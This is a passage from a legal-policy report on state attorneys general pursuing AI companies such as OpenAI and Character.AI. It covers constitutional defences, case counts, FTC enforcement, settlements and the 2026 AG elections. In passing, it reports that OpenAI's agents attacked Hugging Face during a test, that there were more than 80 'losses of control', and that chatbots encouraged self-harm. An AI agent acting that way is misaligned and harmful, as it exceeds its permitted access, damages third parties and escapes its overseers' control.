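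A First Amendment defence is strongest against claims about the content or tone of a chatbot's answers. Florida's allegation that ChatGPT misleads people by using "I" and emotional language is a clear example, because an order to stop would dictate how ChatGPT may phrase its answers. The defence hardly applies to the hacking of Hugging Face or a lender's refusal to make a loan.

### Stopping an AG's demand in federal court

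A company that wants to challenge a civil investigative demand usually has to do so in the AG's state. To sue in federal court instead, it needs to show that the demand violates a federal right and has already injured it. Two recent decisions made it easier for organisations with a First Amendment complaint to bring such a suit.

The first involved Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog in Washington. In November 2023 it reported that advertisements on X were appearing beside antisemitic posts. X sued it four days later, and Texas AG Ken Paxton opened an investigation under the state's deception law the same day. He called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization" and demanded records of its funding, reporting and contacts with advertisers. Media Matters sued Paxton, and a federal judge in Washington blocked the demand while the case continued.

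A federal appeals court upheld that order on 30 May 2025. To win a retaliation claim, wrote Judge Harry Edwards (2025), in *Media Matters for America v. Paxton*, Media Matters had to prove three things:

1. It had engaged in speech that the First Amendment protects.
2. The AG's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.
3. The AG acted because of the speech.

Paxton didn't dispute that his investigation was retaliatory, so the third point was unusually easy to establish. Media Matters also had detailed evidence of harm, including a reporter's sworn statement that his editors had declined to publish two of his articles. A court in Washington could hear the case because Paxton had sent someone there to deliver the demand. Federal judges in Washington also blocked a similar investigation by Missouri's AG, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America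 v. Federal Trade Commission*.

Twitter lost a similar case in 2022. Paxton had sent the company a demand after it banned Donald Trump, and Twitter said the demand chilled its speech. A different appeals court found the claim too vague. An AI company would need much better evidence than Twitter had.

The second decision came from the Supreme Court. First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit in New Jersey, counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. The state's AG at the time, Matthew Platkin, suspected that it misled people and subpoenaed its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers. First Choice challenged the subpoena in federal court, but the lower courts dismissed the suit because no state court had yet ordered the group to comply.

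The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts 9–0 on 29 April 2026, holding that First Choice had standing to sue. The Court reasoned that the subpoena might discourage people from donating as soon as they heard about it, so the injury occurred "not just when a demand is enforced but when it is made", in a passage quoted by *Supreme Court Unanimously Limits State AGs’ Subpoena Power Over Donor Information* (2026). It did not decide whether the subpoena was unconstitutional, as King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) points out. First Choice asked a federal judge in June to block the subpoena, according to Bloomberg Law's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026), and no decision had been reported by early December.

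King & Spalding expects the ruling to give companies more leverage when they negotiate over demands for sensitive information. That seems right, but most AI investigations look very different from these cases. New York's subpoena to OpenAI concerns its products and business practices, and nobody has shown that the AGs sent it to punish the company for its opinions. A demand for OpenAI's private discussions about lobbying, or for the names of users who asked ChatGPT about abortion, would be much easier to challenge.

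A West Virginia case shows why it matters whether a subpoena's recipient sells anything. AG JB McCuskey, who has also sued OpenAI and Snap, subpoenaed ten years of files from two environmental groups. On 29 October 2026, Judge Joseph Goodwin barred him from enforcing the subpoenas for 14 days, according to Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026). Goodwin stressed that the groups promoted ideas rather than products and that McCuskey had not identified any consumer who was cheated. AI companies will find it harder to make the same argument because they sell products to millions of consumers.

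Companies also have to act early, because federal judges usually stay out of a dispute once a state has sued in its own courts. This happened to Snap in Utah, even though Snap had sued first.

### Suing a national company from one state

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts infer from this a limit called the dormant Commerce Clause: even when Congress has passed no law, states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily. Consumer-protection and nuisance laws treat local and out-of-state companies alike, so an AI company would have to argue that they burden interstate trade too heavily.

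Challenging a state law because of its effects in other states is difficult after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small spaces, although farmers in other states produce nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The Supreme Court rejected the industry's challenge, holding that a law is not invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere. An AI company could still argue that its case is different, because a farmer can keep some pigs differently for California, while a developer trains one model for the whole world. That argument is strongest against orders on how to build or test models, such as those that Florida and California want. It hardly applies to an order to correct an advertisement or check users' ages in one state.

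A state court also needs personal jurisdiction, the power to bind a particular defendant. This usually requires a connection between the defendant, the state and the claim. Companies that serve customers in every state will have difficulty denying that connection. TikTok tried to deny it in Kentucky, according to a court order published by the Kentucky Attorney General, but the suit is going ahead.

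Individual executives have a better chance of succeeding with this defence. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts must assess an employee's own contacts with a state, not just the employer's. The defence therefore threatens Florida's claims against Altman and Kentucky's claims against Character.AI's founders more than it threatens the claims against their companies. OpenAI cannot use it in California, where the company has its headquarters.

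### Moving a case to federal court

Moving a suit to federal court can change the judge and the timetable, but it is not a defence. A company can generally move a suit if the suit raises a federal claim or if the opposing parties are citizens of different states. The second ground is usually unavailable when an AG sues, because a state is not a citizen of any state. A company cannot use the first ground merely because it plans to raise a federal defence such as Section 230.

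Florida's suit went back to state court, Dickerson reported, even though one count relies partly on the federal children's privacy law. Defendants can move a case to federal court much more easily when an AG pleads a federal claim outright. California's suit over Hugging Face makes only two claims, both under state law, so OpenAI has little basis for moving it.

### Fair notice

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give people fair warning of what it forbids. AI companies can argue that they could not tell from a 1970s statute how they had to design a chatbot. The hotel company Wyndham argued something similar after hackers broke into its systems three times, saying the FTC had never specified what data security the ban on "unfair" practices required. In 2015 a federal appeals court rejected that argument because Wyndham was entitled only to fair warning that its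 conduct could fall within the statute.

That reasoning favours AGs in most cases, especially if a company knew about a danger and did little about it. The fair-notice defence is more promising against California's nuisance claim, because OpenAI had little reason to expect a court to treat a failed internal test as a public nuisance. It could be stronger still in a criminal case over the Florida shooting, since courts require clearer warning before imposing criminal punishment. Fair notice also matters more for penalties than for injunctions, which govern a company's future conduct. The defence is almost no help to a company accused of advertising a false error rate, because businesses have known for decades that they may not lie about their products.

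## Are attorneys general the main enforcers, and should lawsuits set the rules?

Ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, and law firms tell clients that AGs now lead in enforcing AI rules. Whether they are right depends on the measure. Private plaintiffs have filed more suits against AI companies and have usually filed first. AGs have won bigger payments and wider changes from technology companies, but mostly over social media and privacy. Even if AGs lead, lawsuits may not be a good way to make rules for AI.

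### The law firms' claim

Benesch gives several reasons for the claim, which it made on 22 June 2026. AGs can apply broad existing statutes to AI, and they can demand documents and testimony before they sue. Most AGs are elected, and voters care about AI. AGs also acted first in other new fields, such as data privacy. Federal agencies each have authority over AI only within their own sector, and their procedures are slow.

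These are good reasons to expect AGs to lead, but Benesch offers little evidence that they were doing so in June. Its examples from 2026 include Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI, which the governor's administration brought rather than the AG, and Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI. Florida has extended that investigation to a killing at the University of South Florida because the accused killer also used ChatGPT, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), but it had not charged OpenAI by early December. Benesch's examples of multistate enforcement are a memorandum from Connecticut alone and a nonbinding letter from 44 AGs. The only finished case it cites is Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces, in which Pieces paid no penalty.

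Benesch ends its analysis by offering its help. Gibson Dunn, which called AGs "primary enforcement actors" in July, also has a practice that defends companies against them. Both firms may be right, but they have a reason to present a letter as a threat. Advocates of tougher enforcement make similar claims. The privacy group EPIC (2025) wrote that the role of AGs in enforcing privacy rights had "never been more vital", in a report meant to encourage such enforcement.

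The claim looks stronger now than when Benesch made it, because nine of the ten state suits against OpenAI came later.

### Counting the cases

Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026) lists 12 AI "actions" by state enforcers between January and April 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024. The law firm projects about 36 for 2026 if that pace continues.

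The count of 12 makes enforcement look more extensive than it was, because it includes guidance, letters and statements of priorities. The report's appendix shows that only four of the 12 were suits or investigations aimed at a company, and it records no payment in any of them. At that four-month pace, there would be 12 such suits or investigations in a year.

Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) used AI to collect and organise the data, as it explains in a separate post, and at least one entry is plainly wrong. The report calls a coalition of 57 states and territories against an AI company a "watershed moment", but the country has only 56 AGs. The entry is dated 8 January and lists Kentucky as the lead state and a chatbot provider as the target, so it almost certainly refers to Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, which Kentucky filed alone.

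The report's coverage also ends before the ten suits against OpenAI and West Virginia's November suit against Snap. With Kentucky's, that makes at least 12 suits by AGs over chatbots or AI agents in 2026.

Private plaintiffs have filed many more lawsuits than states have. One tracker counted roughly 80 injury and state lawsuits against OpenAI in October, and states had filed only nine of them. In the week of the eight state suits, private plaintiffs filed another five against the company, Bernard and Hendrix report. Four came from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners, who had already filed about a dozen. The fifth was a proposed class action over children's data. Copyright owners have brought dozens of other suits against AI developers.

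Attorneys general do not bring the most cases, but each state suit seeks to protect everyone in the state, while a typical private suit concerns one person or family. The ten states suing OpenAI have about 86 million residents, a quarter of the US population.

### The FTC's record

The FTC is the AGs' main rival among public enforcers. In September 2024 it announced five AI cases in one day. One was against DoNotPay, which agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer.

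The FTC kept bringing such cases after President Trump returned to office. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when a test had found it right only 53% of the time on general text. This case was stronger than the similar one Texas brought against Pieces, because the FTC published a competing figure. In August 2025 it sued Air AI over promises about how much buyers would earn with its software. In September it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Snap, to hand over information about companion chatbots, but this was for a study, not a lawsuit.

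In December 2025 the FTC also cancelled an order it had obtained in 2024 against Rytr, which sold a writing tool that could produce detailed fake reviews. The order had barred the company from offering that service, but the agency concluded that its complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. In August 2026 the agency gave up disparate-impact cases as well.

The federal retreat is therefore selective. The FTC and the AGs have brought very similar cases on false advertising. AGs lead much more clearly in cases that seek to hold a company responsible for a dangerous design or for what people do with its product, because the FTC abandoned a similar theory in Rytr.

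### The money

AGs can collect money more easily than the FTC can. Most can ask for civil penalties the first time a company deceives consumers, while the FTC generally can do so only if the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's easiest way of getting refunds for consumers.

None of the biggest state recoveries concerns a generative model. Texas's privacy settlements with Meta and Google were partly about facial recognition, and Meta's child-safety settlement of August 2026 was about social media. The suits against OpenAI and Kentucky's suit against Character.AI had produced no payments by early December. Private plaintiffs, however, have obtained a large settlement over language models. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in compensation to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate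 libraries.

Typical state settlements are small. Troutman's database contains 259 investigations and suits over privacy, security or AI since 2020, and only 63 of them ended in a payment. The median payment was $1.2 million, and 12 cases accounted for 96% of the money. These figures need some caution, because Troutman praises two settlements from early 2026 worth about $25 million together but reports a total of $560,000 for the same period.

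### Who acted first?

Families have usually sued AI companies before states did. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and Kentucky sued it 15 months later. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more private suits followed on 6 November, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In June 2026, Florida announced what it called the first state suit against OpenAI, according to the radio station WIXY. The FTC sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand even earlier, in July 2023, almost three years before New York served its subpoena. The FTC's inquiry is not known to have led to a case.

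Attorneys general have sometimes moved faster. Texas settled with Pieces a week before the FTC announced its five cases, and California opened its investigation of Grok the same month the sexualised images spread.

By acting after the families, Kentucky could build on evidence they had already uncovered. A grieving parent also does not need to assemble a case for a whole state. But Kentucky's coming second still counts against Benesch's picture of AGs as the first to respond to new dangers.

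### Changes in what companies do

The clearest example of an AG changing an AI developer's conduct involved the supervision of charities, a power that Benesch does not list. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so it needed to satisfy the AGs of California and Delaware before it could restructure its business. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation of about a year and a half. The investigation ended in concessions on using charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritizing safety and staying in California. Under the arrangement with Delaware, the nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release.

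No private plaintiff or federal agency has obtained anything comparable from OpenAI, but how much safer the company became is less clear. Nine months later, its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A committee that can stop a release does not necessarily prevent accidents that happen before the release.

Other changes are harder to attribute, because a company under pressure from several sides rarely explains which pressure worked, and may not know. In September 2025 California AG Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Sam Altman and by steps OpenAI had taken since the Raine family sued, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bonta had been pressing the company, but the lawsuit came first. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat before any state had sued it, but by then several families had sued, 44 AGs had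 written to the industry, and the FTC had demanded information.

AGs deserve more of the credit for Character.AI's decision to exclude minors' accounts from its bankruptcy sale, which the company made shortly after 42 AGs objected. The student lender Earnest agreed in its settlement with Massachusetts to drop two criteria. If social media counts, no other enforcer has recently won changes as broad as those in the Meta settlement.

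Benesch's claim is most defensible as a statement about public enforcement. Attorneys general do more than federal agencies about harmful chatbots and can win remedies that families cannot, but they don't file most of the lawsuits.

### The case for making rules through lawsuits

A lawsuit against one company can influence a whole industry, because other companies study the result. For *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016), the law professor Danielle Citron interviewed AGs and their staff and found that AGs had shaped privacy practice in this way while Congress did little. AGs did not always have to sue. In 2012 California's AG, Kamala Harris, persuaded Apple, Google and four other companies to make sure that apps in their stores could display a privacy policy.

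A large part of the argument for relying on attorneys general is that they can act quickly. In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, an Iowa-led coalition warned Altman that OpenAI could face sanctions if it failed to preserve documents, according to Forkast. Alabama, a member of the coalition, had issued a subpoena by 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sued less than three months later. House members had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, but it had still not come to a vote.

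However, opening a case is much faster than finishing one. The states took five years to go from investigating Meta to settling with it. *As privacy probes grow more contentious, states warn of more enforcement* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that companies have become less cooperative in state privacy investigations and are dragging them out. If an AI case took five years, the model that caused the harm would probably be out of use long before the case ended.

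A better argument for relying on attorneys general is that there are many of them. If one loses interest in a case, dozens of others can continue, whereas if the FTC changes its mind, as it did about Rytr, there may be no other federal agency that can take over. States can also test different legal theories. Among the eight October suits against OpenAI, Iowa's added a claim over the testing of AI agents and Montana's added one under its privacy law.

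Lawsuits also bring out facts that legislators need. OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control, and the public learned that number from his complaint. A statute requiring companies to report incidents would produce such information more regularly, but legislators have to know about a problem before they can write that statute. Settlements can end a lawsuit before more facts come out, as Meta's did.

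### Objections to it

Companies often complain that they learn what the law requires only after they are accused of breaking it. AGs can reply that they have published advisories, and that a company that knows its chatbot encourages self-harm hardly needs more detailed rules. Earlier settlements also give some guidance. Troutman calls their terms "one of the clearest windows" into how AGs interpret the law.

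A weakness of that reply is that such guidance is scattered and expensive to find. Troutman sells access to its analysis of hundreds of state actions, including non-public information from its lawyers' dealings with AGs. OpenAI can afford such advice, but a start-up may not be able to. Statutes, by contrast, are free to read. The settlements also may not reflect what the law requires, since companies often agree to terms that no judge would have imposed.

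Lawsuits in different states can lead to conflicting orders. If one judge required ChatGPT to end a conversation when a teenager mentions suicide, and another required it to keep talking and offer help, OpenAI could not follow both orders with a single national product. California has grouped many of the private suits there into one proceeding, but no court can combine cases from the courts of different states. Outright conflict is rare because companies usually reach a national settlement before judges issue orders. But the cost of defending ten cases at once can push a company to settle even if its defence is good.

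An AG can choose targets to please a party. Gibson Dunn describes Democratic AGs pursuing surveillance pricing, and Republican AGs pursuing diversity programmes and environmental investment policies. Courts offer some protection, and they blocked Texas's demand for Media Matters' records, but the target must first pay for lawyers. AI is a partial exception because AGs of both parties are pursuing it. A suit that both California's Democratic AG, Rob Bonta, and Iowa's Republican AG would bring is unlikely to be purely partisan.

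A contingent fee, like the one Iowa's AG recommended for its case against OpenAI, gives an outside law firm a reason to favour money over safety. If the firm receives 20% of the payment, a settlement of $100 million with weak safeguards earns it $20 million, while one of $40 million with strong safeguards earns it $8 million. The usual answer is that the AG, not the firm, decides whether to settle. California's supreme court allowed contingent fees in the lead-paint case on that condition in 2010. Small states might also have no other way to sue a company of OpenAI's size. Large states can use their own lawyers, and eight from the California Attorney General's office appear on the complaint against OpenAI.

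Margaret Lemos and Max Minzner argued in *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (2014) that public enforcers pursue large sums partly because a record settlement builds their reputation. Lemos's *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public* (2012) compared suits that AGs bring for their citizens with class actions. Members of a class usually get notice and can opt out or object, but citizens whom an AG represents often can't. The terms of state settlements therefore deserve more scrutiny from judges than they usually get.

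**AGs' offices employ mostly lawyers and few technical staff.** The lack of expertise sometimes shows, as in the request for limits on self-improving models that a judge would struggle to enforce. The offices are growing. Utah's received $4.1 million in new annual funding to keep lawyers and hire more staff, and Bloomberg's *Four Privacy Enforcement Priorities Emerge Among States* (2026) reports that new hires have strengthened privacy enforcement. AGs can also hire experts for a particular case or, as with Meta, make the company accept an independent auditor. This is probably enough for a case about an age check or a misleading advertisement, but much less likely to be enough for an order about how to test the most capable models, because even specialists disagree about that and the right answer may change within months.

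### OpenAI's call for rules that cover everyone

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded to California's suit by calling for "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company had said something similar about the eight October suits.

This is a strong argument about how to make rules, because if a court forces only OpenAI to run slower and safer tests, its competitors gain an advantage. They might also copy only the cheapest parts of a settlement. To address this problem, Meta's settlement tied some of the money to its rivals' conduct, with modest results so far.

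The need for industry-wide rules is a much weaker argument against suing OpenAI. A new statute generally cannot punish what a company did before it passed, so an industry-wide rule would not address the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also has an interest in who writes the rules. Barmann notes that the company and Anthropic supported a comprehensive AI bill in Congress, and the main federal proposals of 2026 would have limited what states can require.

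Lawsuits work well against conduct that is wrong under any reasonable rule, such as misleading parents about a safety feature. They are a poor way to settle technical questions with many acceptable answers, such as how many hours of testing a new model needs. A legislature or an expert agency can hear from the whole industry before setting a rule, and can revise the rule later.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

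Democrats gained five AG offices on 3 November, in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. The new balance is 29 Democrats to 22 Republicans, counting the District of Columbia, and 11 new AGs will take office in January, according to WilmerHale's *2026 State Attorney General Elections* (2026). Many of the new AGs are sceptical of AI. According to NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026), Alaska's incoming Democratic governor has also chosen an AG to replace a Republican, which would make the balance 30 to 21. About seven in ten Americans will live in a state with a Democratic AG.

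The most important change may be in Texas, where the Democrat Nathan Johnson will replace Ken Paxton as attorney general. Paxton, who brought the Pieces case and won the privacy settlements with Meta and Google, ran for the Senate and lost. James Tierney of Harvard Law School told NPR that Republican AGs will miss the size of the Texas office, which other conservative states cannot match. Losing that office could weaken Republican coalitions on many subjects, but it may matter less for AI, where Texas often acted alone.

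Swain Wood, a WilmerHale partner who helped write the firm's analysis, expects more bipartisan coalitions on economic issues. New Democratic AGs in closely divided states have a reason to choose popular cases, and suing AI companies over harm to children is popular with both parties.

The results cast doubt on the argument that elections hold AGs accountable for how they enforce the law. Brenna Bird, who announced Iowa's suit against OpenAI less than three weeks before the vote, lost 51–49 to Nate Willems, but there is little sign that the suit hurt or helped her. WilmerHale found that people voted largely along party lines and that Senate races influenced the AG results. If voters choose an AG by party, they are not judging particular lawsuits, and careful enforcement may not decide who wins.

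Elections can still change what happens to a case. A suit belongs to the state, so it continues when the AG leaves, but the successor can settle, narrow or drop it. New AGs will take over Iowa's and Kansas's suits against OpenAI. Willems campaigned on consumer protection and corporate accountability, so he seems unlikely to abandon Iowa's suit, though he may want different terms from Bird's.
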